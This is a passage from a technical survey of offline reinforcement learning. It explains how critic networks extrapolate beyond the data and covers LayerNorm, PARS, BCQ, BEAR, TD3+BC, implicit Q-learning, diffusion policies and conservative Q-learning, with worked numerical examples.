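Yue and colleagues object that the theory behind DR3 assumes near-zero training error, which is uncommon in reinforcement learning. They also added the regularizer to diffusion Q-learning, another offline algorithm, and found no substantial benefit on AntMaze despite an extensive search for a good setting. Both groups describe a network that links a recorded pair too closely to the pair in its target, but Kumar and colleagues attribute this to noise in training, while Yue and colleagues attribute it to the way an ordinary ReLU network extrapolates.

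### Straight lines far from the data

A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function, so its output becomes linear once the input is far enough from the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that this happens almost as soon as the input leaves the training range. They trained networks on curved functions and examined the predictions along straight lines from the origin. Outside the training range, a linear fit always explained more than 99% of the variation in the predictions. They proved that predictions become linear for infinitely wide two-layer networks, and saw the same behavior in ordinary networks of different widths and depths.

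Such a network can extrapolate correctly if the true function is linear and the training data cover every direction, but it cannot follow most curves beyond the training data. The theorem applies only to ReLU, but other activations may not be safer. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) report that a network with GELU, a smoother activation, diverged on both sides of its training range.

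A value network that extrapolates linearly continues whatever trend it learned at the edge of the data. For example, a robot's recorded motor commands might go up to 60% of full force. If the predicted value increases with force near 60%, the network is likely to predict still higher values at 100%, even if a command that strong would knock the robot over. A downward trend would instead make the unseen commands look worse than the recorded ones.

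Linear extrapolation also strengthens self-excitation, because the kernel between a recorded input and a distant one grows with the distance. In a two-layer network with two inputs, Yue and colleagues found that changing the prediction at (0.1, 0.2) changed the prediction at (4, 4) by about 4.5 times as much. In the one-sample example, a factor of 1.2 was enough for divergence. Extreme actions gain the most from each update, so they tend to become the highest-rated and enter the targets. In the runs that diverged, the chosen actions were almost exactly at the limit of the allowed range.

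*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) reports the same drift when the training targets contain no unseen actions. The experiment trained a critic with offline SARSA, then a policy to pick the actions the critic rated highest. The table gives the average action size as a percentage of the largest possible.

| Actions measured | Hopper | Pen (a simulated hand) | Small AntMaze | Largest AntMaze |
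|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded in the dataset | 62% | 84% | 81% | 81% |
| Rated highest by an ordinary critic | 95% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Rated highest by a critic with LayerNorm | 94% | 99% | 99% | 98% |

Self-excitation through unseen actions cannot have caused this, since SARSA uses only recorded actions. The critic's extrapolation was apparently enough to place the highest values at the edge. The measurements show where the highest estimates lie but not how far they exceed the true values. Actions at the edge may be the right choice in some tasks, but they are unlikely to be right in nearly every state of four such different datasets.

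### Predictions that return to an average

Other experiments suggest that networks make much less extreme predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested image and text networks on eight datasets. The more the test inputs differed from the training data, the closer the predictions came to a constant, which was roughly the best prediction possible without using the input. For a network that minimizes squared error, as most critics do, that constant is the average of the training targets.

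Kang and colleagues explain this by arguing that unfamiliar inputs tend to match the learned weights poorly, so the signal they produce shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mainly on the biases, the numbers that each layer adds regardless of the input. In the trained networks, the biases alone gave a prediction close to the best constant.

In one test, a network predicted the reward for each of 11 actions. Ten actions each assigned the image to a different class, which earned 1 if correct and −4 if wrong. The other was to abstain, for a reward of 0. Naming a class without any information about the image earns −3.5 on average. As the researchers added noise to the images, the predictions for naming a class approached this average, and an agent that chose the action with the highest prediction abstained more often.

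Xu and colleagues and Kang and colleagues studied different ways of being far from the data, so their results are compatible. Xu and colleagues made the input larger along a fixed direction, which also makes the signal inside the network larger. Kang and colleagues mostly changed the content of images and text, and the signal became smaller. A critic that receives joint angles and motor commands is probably closer to Xu's setting, and one that receives screen images is probably closer to Kang's.

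If a network extrapolates linearly, its value estimates become more extreme with distance from the training data, so the worst overestimates should lie at the edge of the allowed range. A network that returns to a constant would instead give every very unfamiliar state about the average value. This is too high for a state that leads to disaster and too low for an excellent one, but it is extreme only if bootstrapping has already inflated the targets. Kang and colleagues left Q-learning to future work, so it is uncertain how well this prediction holds for value networks.

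The exceptions they found are a reason for caution. Adversarial inputs, which an optimizer alters to mislead a network, produced stronger internal signals than normal inputs and moved the predictions away from the constant. An actor that adjusts its actions to raise the critic's output performs a similar search, so it may find actions for which the pattern fails. The pattern also failed in a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Adding speckled noise raised the estimates, perhaps because the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. An unfamiliar state might similarly receive a high value because it contains something that usually precedes a reward.

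### How LayerNorm limits the growth

Layer normalization, or LayerNorm, shifts and rescales a layer's outputs for each input so that they have a fixed mean and spread. If an extreme action makes all the outputs ten times as large, the rescaling cancels the increase. Yue and colleagues show that with LayerNorm, the kernel between a recorded input and any other input, however distant, stays below a fixed limit. In their two-input example, training at one point with LayerNorm had its strongest effect near that point.

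Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that a single LayerNorm anywhere in an infinitely wide network trained until it fits its data is enough to keep the network's expected output bounded for every input. Without LayerNorm, the output grows without limit for some datasets. In experiments with small networks and one-dimensional data, the predictions of ordinary networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those of networks with LayerNorm soon leveled off.

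The guarantee depends on training by gradient descent, because other weights that fit the same data could produce unlimited outputs. It also assumes fixed targets. A critic's targets contain its own outputs, so a bound that depends on the size of the targets does not by itself prevent the outputs and targets from rising together.

In practice, LayerNorm has worked well against divergence. Yue and colleagues kept only 1% of the transitions in nine D4RL locomotion datasets and found that the value estimates of every offline algorithm they tested diverged, including algorithms designed to avoid or penalize unfamiliar actions. Adding LayerNorm to the critic raised CQL's total score over the nine tasks from 50 to 300. TD3+BC, a version of TD3 that also trains the actor to imitate the data, improved from 70 to 228. With the complete datasets, LayerNorm made little difference.

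LayerNorm also reduced the need for imitation. In a large AntMaze task, diffusion Q-learning with weak imitation at first scored reasonably well, but then its values diverged and its score fell to zero. With strong imitation the values were stable, but the data contained so many poor routes that the robot never got out of the maze. Adding LayerNorm kept the values stable with weak imitation, and the robot performed consistently well. Across six AntMaze tasks, LayerNorm raised the average score from 29.6 to 73.1.

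In these tests, weight decay, which keeps weights small, and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, hardly affected the divergence. Batch normalization, which rescales outputs using statistics from a whole batch of inputs, made the Q-values oscillate. Weight normalization helped, but less than LayerNorm.

LayerNorm may also help agents that collect their own data. On Hopper and Walker, the actor-critic algorithm SAC scored close to zero without its slowly updated target network. Adding LayerNorm to this version made it perform as well as standard SAC.

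### Bending the estimates downward

Values outside the data can be limited and still be higher than the values inside. As the table of action sizes shows, the highest-valued actions stayed at the edge of the allowed range even when the critic had LayerNorm. The same 2025 study therefore proposes PARS, a method meant to make estimates level off or fall beyond the recorded actions. The goal is to keep unseen actions from getting higher estimates than the best recorded ones, not to estimate their values accurately, since the data cannot show whether the true values rise or fall there.

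PARS keeps LayerNorm and multiplies all rewards by a large constant. This leaves the best policy unchanged but affects what the network learns. Larger rewards create larger differences between the values of similar actions, and because LayerNorm keeps the layer's outputs in a fixed range, the network needs finer features to represent those differences. The network then treats actions outside the recorded range as less similar to recorded ones. Training on recorded actions therefore raises the values of these outside actions less, and they stay closer to zero, where the network's outputs start. The argument holds only if target values are positive, because otherwise an estimate near zero would not be low.

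In a toy example, the network learned values inside a circle and had to extrapolate to the rest of a square. Without LayerNorm, the predictions outside the circle were far higher than those inside. LayerNorm reduced them but still left them too high relative to those inside. Only LayerNorm combined with a reward scale of 100 brought them down clearly.

The other part of PARS is a penalty on infeasible actions, which the robot cannot perform. If motor commands range from −1 to 1, the method samples impossible commands, for example between 100 and 200 in either direction, and trains the critic to give them the lowest value possible in the task. The estimates must then decrease somewhere between the recorded actions and these distant points. The large distance leaves the critic room to fit the values of possible actions. Performance suffered when the sampled commands were too close to the allowed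 range, probably because the penalty also distorted the values of actions the robot could take.

PARS averaged 81.6 on eight AntMaze tasks, compared with 60.6 for the best of ten earlier methods and 20.5 for TD3+BC, on which it builds. Its two new components may not account for the whole improvement, because it also uses several critics. In separate tests of the components, larger rewards helped consistently only when combined with LayerNorm. The penalty improved the scores further, but by less when the rewards were already large.

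Neither component is aimed at unseen actions that lie between groups of recorded ones. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves, for infinitely wide two-layer networks, a limit on how much the Q-value of a recorded action can differ from that of an unseen action within a given distance. This offers some reassurance about actions very close to the data, but in a wide gap between recorded actions, the nearest one may be too far away for the limit to be useful.

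## Staying close to recorded behavior: batch-constrained and in-sample learning

LayerNorm and PARS change what a critic predicts for actions outside the data. Another family of methods instead keeps the agent from using those predictions, by restricting it to actions recorded in the dataset or actions similar to them.

### One missing action in a table

A very small task shows the effect. In state s₁, the only recorded action leads to s₂ and gives no reward. In s₂, the recorded action gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Another action available in s₂ ends the episode with no reward, but it never occurs in the data. The agent stores its values in a table, and the entry for the missing action happens to start at 5.

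At γ = 0.9, the Q-learning target for the action in s₁ is 0 + 0.9 × max(1, 5) = 4.5. No recorded transition changes the 5, so the 4.5 stays however long training lasts. When the agent acts, it moves to s₂, takes the action it values at 5 and receives no reward.

Batch-constrained Q-learning uses the same update but takes the maximum only over actions that the dataset records in s′. The target for s₁ becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which is correct, and the agent collects the reward of 1.

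Fujimoto and colleagues (2019) prove that Q-learning on a fixed dataset converges to the correct values for a task that differs from the intended one. In that task, every unrecorded action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its initial estimate. If the values are stored in a table, starting every entry at a very low value would solve the problem. This doesn't work with a neural network, because training on recorded actions also changes the estimates for unrecorded ones.

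A policy is batch-constrained if the dataset contains every state-action pair that the policy visits. In a deterministic environment, the data determine a policy's exact value, whatever the rewards are, if and only if the policy is batch-constrained. At least one such policy exists if the dataset includes the starting state and every recorded next state either ends the episode or has a recorded action of its own. Datasets of complete episodes meet this condition.

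Under the same conditions, batch-constrained Q-learning finds the best batch-constrained policy. From any recorded state, this policy does at least as well as the one that produced the data. It can do better by joining parts of different episodes, which researchers call stitching. If one episode takes a short path to a doorway but then misses the goal, and another takes a long path to the same doorway and then reaches the goal, the learned policy can take the short path and then reach the goal.

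The guarantee depends on the environment being deterministic. When outcomes are partly random, an agent that uses only recorded actions can still overestimate values, because model bias remains and taking a maximum makes it worse. Suppose s₂ has ten recorded actions, each of which pays 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and each occurs once in the data. The chance that at least one of them paid is 1,023 in 1,024, and the maximum picks one that did. Batch-constrained Q-learning then gives s₁ a value of 0.9, although the true value is 0.45.

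### How BCQ proposes actions

A robot's motor commands vary continuously, so a dataset hardly ever contains the same state twice, let alone with several actions to compare. BCQ, the deep-learning version of the method, therefore replaces the list of recorded actions with a variational autoencoder, a network that can generate new examples similar to its training data. The encoder turns a recorded state and action into a distribution over lists of numbers, and the decoder reconstructs the action from the state and a list drawn from that distribution. After training, the decoder can take a state and a list of random numbers and produce an action like those recorded in similar states. BCQ keeps the random numbers within a narrow range to avoid unusual actions.

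For each recorded transition (s, a, r, s′), BCQ computes the target as follows:

1. The generative model proposes ten actions for s′.
2. A perturbation network shifts each of them by at most a fixed amount Φ. It learns to shift them in the direction that raises the critic's estimate.
3. Two critics rate each shifted action. BCQ combines the ratings by giving the lower one a weight of 0.75 and the higher one a weight of 0.25.
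4. The highest combined rating, discounted and added to r, is the target for both critics.

If the critics give one action values of 20 and 4 and another 9 and 9, the plain averages are 12 and 9, but the weighted values are 8 and 9, so the target uses the action with equal values. When BCQ acts, it again generates and shifts ten actions, then takes the one with the highest value from the first critic.

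The number of proposals and the size of Φ determine how closely the agent follows the data. BCQ imitates the recorded behavior when it has one proposal and no shift, and becomes ordinary Q-learning when proposals and shifts are unlimited.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested BCQ on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, using the three kinds of data on which DDPG had failed in Hopper. They also tested it on imperfect demonstrations, made up of 100,000 transitions from an expert that took random actions 30% of the time and added heavy noise to the rest. BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the policy that generated the data in every task. It used the same settings throughout, and its value estimates stayed stable. Behavioral cloning, which trains a network to copy the recorded actions, beat BCQ only on pure expert data.

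BCQ's stability came from the restriction. On expert data, allowing larger shifts lowered its scores and made its value estimates less stable. Slightly different settings also caused occasional instability in HalfCheetah after 750,000 or more training steps. Fujimoto and colleagues suspect that the generative model had begun to propose actions unlike the recorded ones. The agent still performed well in these runs, probably because it stayed close to imitating the recorded behavior.

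### BEAR and the range of recorded actions

In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) argue that BCQ stays too close to the data. Suppose a recorded policy walks left and right along a corridor at random, and the data show that the goal is on the right. A new policy that has to match the recorded frequencies will also wander, but it could go right every time if it only had to choose among recorded actions.

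BEAR constrains the learned policy to the support of the data, meaning the actions that the behavior policy takes with more than some small probability. The learned policy can choose any action within the support with any probability.

They derive a bound that shows what is at stake in choosing the constraint. Let δ be the average error that each round of training leaves in the estimates, C a measure of how far the permitted policies can stray from the data, and α the loss from excluding the best policy. In the long run, the average error in the values is at most

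γ/(1 − γ)² × Cδ + α/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, this bound is 9,900Cδ + 100α. Permitting more policies lowers α but raises C. The training error δ has a much larger multiplier than α, the loss from restricting the policies. These multipliers describe the worst case, so they do not predict the actual error.

BEAR has access to the behavior policy only through samples. It compares a few actions from the actor with a few from the data, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, and trains the actor to maximize estimated value while keeping this statistic below 0.05. With so few samples, the statistic depends mostly on whether the two sets of actions cover the same range, and much less on how often each action occurs. Four or five samples worked slightly better than ten, which fits this explanation.

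Kumar and colleagues tested BEAR on a million transitions from a partly trained policy, which they consider the most realistic case. BEAR beat BCQ and ordinary TD3 by large margins, and BCQ often did no better than behavioral cloning. BEAR also matched a near-optimal policy when trained on that policy's data. When trained on data from random actions, it did better than the average episode in that data.

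TD3 often did well on the random data too, even without a constraint. This supports the diagnosis behind all these methods, because a policy that acts at random makes every action equally likely and leaves none out-of-distribution. When Kumar and colleagues replaced BEAR's statistic with one that compares frequencies, performance on the partly trained policy's data fell. BEAR did not completely remove the instability, since its performance still sometimes declined in long training runs.

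### An imitation term in the actor's objective

BCQ and BEAR both need extra networks or an extra constrained optimization. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, asked how little would be enough. Their method, TD3+BC, leaves TD3's critics unchanged and trains the actor π to maximize

λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where a is the action recorded in s and λ sets the weight of the critic's estimate. They also rescale each feature of the state to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. These two changes matched the best offline algorithms of the time on D4RL and took less than half the computing time.

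The squared term penalizes unfamiliar actions without forbidding them. Suppose a dataset records a motor command of 0.3, and the critic's estimate rises by 2 for each unit increase in the command. With λ = 0.1, the actor's best choice is a command of 0.4. If the critic wrongly extrapolates a slope of 10, the best choice becomes 0.8, so a steep enough error can still move the actor away from the data.

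Researchers still build on this simple recipe. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) reviewed small design choices in later algorithms and used them to build ReBRAC. In their tests on 51 datasets, some with camera images as input, ReBRAC performed best among methods without ensembles of critics. TD7, introduced in *For SALE* (Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues, 2023), adds the imitation term to its actor only when it learns offline.

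TD7 also limits the next-state value in each target to the range of values that the critic assigns to recorded state-action pairs. In the table example, this would replace the 5 with 1, the highest value of any recorded pair, and s₁ would get the correct value of 0.9. However, the upper limit is the highest value anywhere in the dataset, so in a larger task a worthless action in one state could still look as good as the best action in another.

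### Implicit Q-learning

The actions that BCQ generates, or that BEAR's actor proposes, resemble the recorded ones but usually do not occur in the dataset, and the targets still use their estimated values. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) asked whether a method could find the best recorded actions without ever using the estimated value of an unseen one.

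SARSA already avoids unseen actions, but it learns the value of average recorded behavior, including the mistakes. Implicit Q-learning, or IQL, trains an additional network V(s) to predict a value near the top of the range of Q-values for recorded actions. It does so by changing the squared-error loss. If u = Q(s, a) − V(s), the loss is

τu² when u is positive, and (1 − τ)u² when u is negative.

The value that minimizes this loss is called the τ-expectile. At τ = 0.5, errors in both directions count equally and V(s) is the mean. At τ = 0.9, an error counts nine times as much when V(s) is too low as when it is too high, so V(s) moves up toward the values of the best recorded actions.

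If one recorded action in a state is worth 10 and the others are worth 0, the expectile depends on τ and on how often the good action occurs.

| τ | V(s) if 1 in 4 recorded actions is good | V(s) if 1 in 100 is good |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the mean) | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.1 |

As τ approaches 1, the expectile approaches the maximum of 10 in both columns. Kostrikov and colleagues prove this for any bounded set of values. But at the settings people use, a rare good action barely raises V(s).

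The drawback of a higher τ is that it also gives more weight to estimates that are too high by chance. Rawat describes τ = 0.7 as a balance between using the best observed actions and limiting the effect of noise. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), a high τ reduced IQL's total return by 16.2%.

IQL trains Q(s, a) toward r + γV(s′) with ordinary squared error. Keeping Q and V separate prevents lucky outcomes from inflating an action's value. For example, if an action leads with equal probability to an outcome worth 10 or one worth −10, applying the expectile with τ = 0.9 directly to the outcomes would value the action at 8. In IQL, Q(s, a) first averages the outcomes to 0, and the expectile is then applied across actions.

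In the table example, s₂ has one recorded action, worth 1, so V(s₂) is 1 for any τ and s₁ gets 0.9. But the entry for the missing action is still 5, and an agent that chose the highest Q-value would take that action and receive no reward. Keeping unseen actions out of the targets protects the values of recorded actions, but the agent still needs a safe way to choose actions. The SARSA critics described earlier had the same weakness. Their targets contained only recorded actions, yet they gave their highest values to actions at the edge of the allowed range.

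IQL therefore trains its policy by advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates each recorded action with weight exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))), so actions with higher estimated values count more. With β = 1, the weight is about 7.4 when Q(s, a) is 2 above V(s), and 0.37 when it is 1 below. This training evaluates the critic only at recorded actions.

In continuous tasks, IQL still relies on generalization. If a state occurs only once in the data, with one action, the network can estimate the best available value there only from similar states. Kostrikov and colleagues regard this as a strength of the method. It also means V(s) can be too high if an action that is good in states the network treats as similar would fail in s.

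IQL achieved the best results of its time on D4RL, with the largest gains in AntMaze, where the robot has to stitch together parts of poor routes. Park and colleagues confirmed the advantage in 2024. On a large AntMaze task, policies trained with SARSA values scored 0 under all three training methods they tried, while policies trained with IQL values scored between 12 and 24. IQL is still a standard method, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it as the main example of offline improvement without maximizing over actions that the data do not support.

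### Getting a policy from the values

IQL learns its value function without using a policy, so researchers can train different policies from the same values. Park and colleagues compared AWR with two alternatives. DDPG+BC trains an actor to raise the critic's estimate while imitating the data, much like TD3+BC. SfBC samples actions from an imitation policy and takes the one with the highest estimate, much like BCQ without its perturbation network. The scores below all use IQL values. They are averages over different amounts of training data and are comparable only within a row.

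| Task and source of the data | AWR | DDPG+BC | SfBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory policies | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Cheetah, exploratory policies | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Hopper, partly trained policy | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| Large AntMaze, noisy expert | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Robot arm with camera images | 23 | 20 | 14 |

DDPG+BC roughly matched or beat AWR in 15 of 16 combinations of task and value function. The choice of policy training method often affected the score more than the choice of value function.

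Park and colleagues give several reasons. AWR's actions always lie between recorded ones, while DDPG+BC can go somewhat beyond them if the critic's estimates rise in that direction. AWR also learns from few examples when β is large. A weight of e¹⁰ is about 3,000 times a weight of e², so a handful of transitions can dominate. On a small dataset, the policy overfitted badly. Every weight is also positive, so with limited data a flexible network can memorize all the recorded actions, good and bad.

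Some extrapolation helped, at least when the targets contained none, which is evidence against the strictest version of staying close to the data. With such targets, an error in the estimate for an unseen action can lead the policy to one bad choice, but it cannot feed back into the value function. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) accordingly describes IQL with either AWR or a DDPG-style policy.

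### Diffusion and flow policies

All of these methods need some model of the recorded behavior, and simple models can misrepresent it. Suppose half the drivers in a dataset steer left around an obstacle and half steer right. Driving straight ahead has the smallest average squared distance from the recorded actions, so an imitation term like the one in TD3+BC would pull the actor toward hitting the obstacle, which no driver in the data did.

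Newer methods generate actions with diffusion or flow models, which are also used to generate images. A diffusion policy starts with random noise and removes it in steps until an action remains. A flow policy learns a velocity at each point between noise and data, then follows these velocities from noise to an action. Both can represent several separate groups of actions, so if the data contains left turns and right turns, the policy can generate one or the other instead of an average of the two.

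Most of the resulting algorithms combine such a policy with an approach described above. *Moment Matching Q-Learning* (Liang, Liu and Zhang, 2026) describes diffusion Q-learning as Q-learning plus imitation with a diffusion policy, and IDQL as IQL with a diffusion policy. Flow Q-learning (2025) trains a second network to reproduce the flow policy's output more quickly.

Diffusion and flow policies can be slow because generating one action can take many passes through the network, and training needs a new action for every target. Liang and colleagues train a policy that can jump across several generation steps at once. They compare the results of longer and shorter jumps using the maximum mean discrepancy, the statistic that BEAR used to compare actions. Their method was faster than other diffusion and flow policies and scored about as well or better on D4RL. It also adapted faster when the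 agent later collected new data.

*Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines a diffusion policy with a correction to the critic that moves each target a fraction η of the way toward an estimate of the recorded behavior's value. If the policy in the table example still chose the missing action, η = 0.5 would lower the value of s₁ from 4.5 to 3.3, compared with a true value of 0.9 for the recorded behavior. The correction therefore reduces overestimates, but the method relies on the diffusion policy to avoid most of them. Dong and colleagues report better scores than earlier methods in several groups of D4RL tasks.

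Learned values can still diverge with a more accurate model of the data, as diffusion Q-learning did in the AntMaze tests of LayerNorm when its imitation term was weak. A better model also adds no information about unrecorded actions.

### Better actions that the data do not contain

If the missing action in s₂ were worth 10 instead of 0, the dataset would be the same. Batch-constrained Q-learning and IQL would still value s₁ at 0.9, and the agent would still collect 1 instead of 10. No offline method can distinguish these two cases from the data alone. The reason to avoid the action is an assumption that unrecorded actions with high estimates are usually worth less than estimated, and the methods differ in how strongly they rely on it.

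| Method | A better action stays unused if |
|---|---|
| BCQ | The generative model proposes nothing within Φ of it |
| BEAR | It lies outside the estimated range of recorded actions |
| TD3+BC | Its estimated advantage does not make up for its distance from the recorded action |
| IQL with AWR | It does not lie between recorded actions, or similar recorded actions are too rare |

According to Dong and colleagues, a tight constraint on the policy passes on the weaknesses of the recorded behavior, while a loose one allows unfamiliar actions and the errors in their estimated values. The best setting depends on the data. Close imitation suits expert data, whereas data from a random policy contain little worth imitating but cover many actions.

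Finding that setting is harder than benchmark results suggest. Researchers usually choose settings by running the trained agent in the simulator, even though offline learning is supposed to make this unnecessary. Park and colleagues tuned policy training separately for each combination of task and dataset size. When Fujimoto and Gu removed the minor implementation changes from two earlier offline algorithms, performance dropped sharply in many D4RL tasks. They note that the original researchers had probably chosen those changes using the same tasks. A hospital or factory that cannot test policies freely can probably expect worse results than the published scores.

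### Unfamiliar states at test time

The guarantee for batch-constrained policies assumes that the agent repeats recorded actions exactly. A neural policy outputs slightly different actions, and as in imitation learning, the deviations can add up until the agent is far from every recorded state. A rule to stay close to the recorded action then gives no guidance, because no action was recorded near that state. BCQ's generative model still outputs ten candidate actions there, but they are extrapolations from the data.

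Fujimoto and Gu noticed a symptom of this when they ran each trained policy for ten episodes and compared its worst episode with its average. Policies trained online performed consistently, but those from every offline algorithm they tested varied widely, so a policy with a good average could still fail badly in some episodes. TD3+BC's policy is deterministic, so randomness in the policy cannot be the cause. They suspect poor generalization to states missing from the data, and say that TD3+BC does not solve the problem.

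Park and colleagues found support for this suspicion when they let offline agents continue learning. They measured how far each agent's actions were from the expert's, and this distance predicted the agent's score better when measured in states the agent itself reached than in recorded or held-out states.

Another of their experiments shows that a policy's error on recorded states can be a poor guide to its performance. They trained two imitation policies to navigate a maze. One received the robot's position as ordinary coordinates, and the other received a transformed version containing the same information. The two policies had nearly the same error on both training and held-out data, but one reached its goals substantially more often because it made smaller errors in the states it encountered on its own. Neither policy used a value function, so value errors cannot explain the difference.

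More varied data help. Park and colleagues recorded an expert with different amounts of noise added to its actions, in a maze and in a task where a simulated hand turns a pen. More noise made the recorded actions worse but generally led to better offline agents, because the data covered more of the states the agents later reached. They recommend choosing wide coverage over expert quality when collecting data, especially around the states a good policy would visit.

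When the dataset is fixed, the policy can still adapt at test time. Park and colleagues adjusted single actions and also kept training the actor on the states it reached, using the original critic and a penalty for moving far from the original policy. This improved scores in many tasks, but it relies on the critic's estimates in the states where the data support them least, so it can work only if those estimates still rank the actions roughly correctly.

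Park and colleagues measured distance from an expert's action, which is misleading when several very different actions are equally good, and their comparison of ways to train policies covered only continuous actions. They also note that no method can guarantee good actions in unfamiliar states without wider data or assumptions about the task, because those states could be arbitrarily different from the recorded ones.

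## Lowering the value of unfamiliar actions: conservative Q-learning

BCQ, BEAR and IQL limit which actions enter the training targets or the policy, but they do not correct the critic's estimates for other actions. In the table example with one missing action, IQL gives s₁ the correct value, but the missing action in s₂ keeps its value of 5. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers that value. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) adds a term to the critic's loss that lowers the estimates for actions the agent favors and raises those for recorded actions. An actor can then maximize the critic's estimate without a separate constraint.

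### The penalty

For a batch of recorded transitions, the loss is

½ · mean[(Q(s, a) − y)²] + α · (mean[Q(s, ã)] − mean[Q(s, a)])

The squared term is the usual temporal-difference (TD) loss, which measures the gap between the estimate for a recorded action a and its bootstrapped target y. In the penalty, ã is an action that the agent might choose in the same state. Minimizing the penalty lowers Q(s, ã) and raises Q(s, a), and α sets the strength of both effects. If the agent would choose the recorded action, the two effects cancel.

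The action ã can come from the current policy. The most common version of CQL instead uses a softmax, which gives each action a weight proportional to exp(Q), so the highest estimates get most of the weight. Kumar and colleagues derive it by looking for the distribution of ã that makes the penalty largest, with a bonus for spreading the weight over many actions. The penalty for a recorded pair then becomes

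log Σ exp(Q(s, a′)) − Q(s, a)

where the sum runs over all actions a′. With continuous actions, the algorithm estimates the sum from ten random actions and ten from the current policy. The whole change takes about 20 lines of code on top of an existing algorithm.

Suppose a state has three actions with Q = (1, 1, 3), and the data are split evenly between the two actions valued at 1. The softmax weights are about (0.11, 0.11, 0.79) and the data frequencies are (0.5, 0.5, 0). The gradient of the penalty is the weights minus the frequencies, about (−0.39, −0.39, +0.79), so gradient descent raises the values of the recorded actions and lowers the value of the unseen one. With α = 1 and a step size of 1, one step on the penalty alone changes the values to about (1.39, 1.39, 2.21).

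| Steps | Each recorded action | Unseen action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 1.39 | 2.21 |
| 2 | 1.66 | 1.68 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 1.34 |

In full training, the TD loss moves the values of the recorded actions back toward their targets, but nothing raises the value of the unseen action. As that value falls, its softmax weight shrinks, until the weights of the recorded actions match their data frequencies and the penalty no longer affects them. If both recorded actions have a target of 1, their values end up at 1. The same process would lower the value of the missing action in s₂ from 5 to below 1, and s₁ would then get the correct target of 0.9.

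The penalty also distorts the values of recorded actions when their targets differ. If two equally frequent actions have targets of 0 and 2, their values settle at about 0.48 and 1.52 with α = 1, and at about 0.83 and 1.17 with α = 5. The better action still ranks higher, but a strong penalty shrinks the difference enough that other errors can hide it.

### What the lower bound covers

Kumar and colleagues prove that CQL's estimates are too low in a specific sense. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and β(a|s) the action's frequency in the data for that state. If the values are in a table and ã comes from the policy, each round of training sets

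Q(s, a) = y − α(π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1)

The estimate therefore falls for actions that the policy takes more often than the data do, and rises for those it takes less often. Suppose the data are split evenly between two actions, the policy takes them 90% and 10% of the time, and α = 1. One round lowers the value of the action the policy takes more often by 0.8 and raises the value of the other by 0.8. The average value, weighted by how often the policy takes each action, falls by 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.64.

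This average reduction is α times

D(s) = Σ π(a|s)(π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1)

which is zero if the policy matches the data and positive otherwise. The main theorem bounds the policy's expected value V(s). With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate V̂(s) satisfies, at every recorded state,

V̂(s) ≤ V(s) − α · (discounted sum of D) + (discounted sum of C·R/((1 − γ)√n))

Both sums run over the states that the policy would visit from s. R is the largest possible reward, n is the number of times a state occurs in the data, and C depends on δ and on how noisy the rewards and transitions are. The estimate is a lower bound if α exceeds C·R/((1 − γ)√n·D) at every recorded state. If the data showed the exact average outcome of every action, any positive α would be enough.

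Individual Q-values can still be too high, as the rare action in the example shows. A simpler penalty, which lowers Q(s, ã) without raising Q(s, a), makes every Q-value at every recorded state a lower bound on the true value if α is large enough. But Levine and colleagues note that this penalty tends to underestimate values far too much. Kumar and colleagues also prove that the term that raises values must use the data distribution, because with any other distribution the method would overestimate the value of some policy.

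The required α is hard to calculate in practice. With C = 1, R = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 100 and D = 0.64, it is about 16, whereas Kumar and colleagues used fixed values from 0.5 to 4 on Atari. The theorem uses the count for each state, but its proof uses the count for each state-action pair, which is smaller and so requires a larger α. If the policy matches the data exactly, D is zero and no α can offset errors from a small sample.

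The theorem also assumes that the values are stored in a table and that every action occurs at least once in every recorded state. The second assumption excludes the unseen action in the example, even though such actions motivate the method. For them, the support for CQL comes from the direction of the gradient and from experiments. Kumar and colleagues extend the bound to linear functions, and to neural networks under the assumptions of kernel theory with one gradient step per round. They leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

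The bound applies to a fixed policy, but the policy changes during training. Another theorem covers this case if the policy stays close to the softmax of the current Q-values, so Kumar and colleagues trained the actor more slowly than the critic. They also show that the policy with the highest penalized value maximizes the difference between its return in a model built from the recorded transitions and α/(1 − γ) times its average D. When Q-values are stored in a table, CQL therefore acts like a soft constraint toward recorded behavior, without training a model of that behavior.

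### The original results

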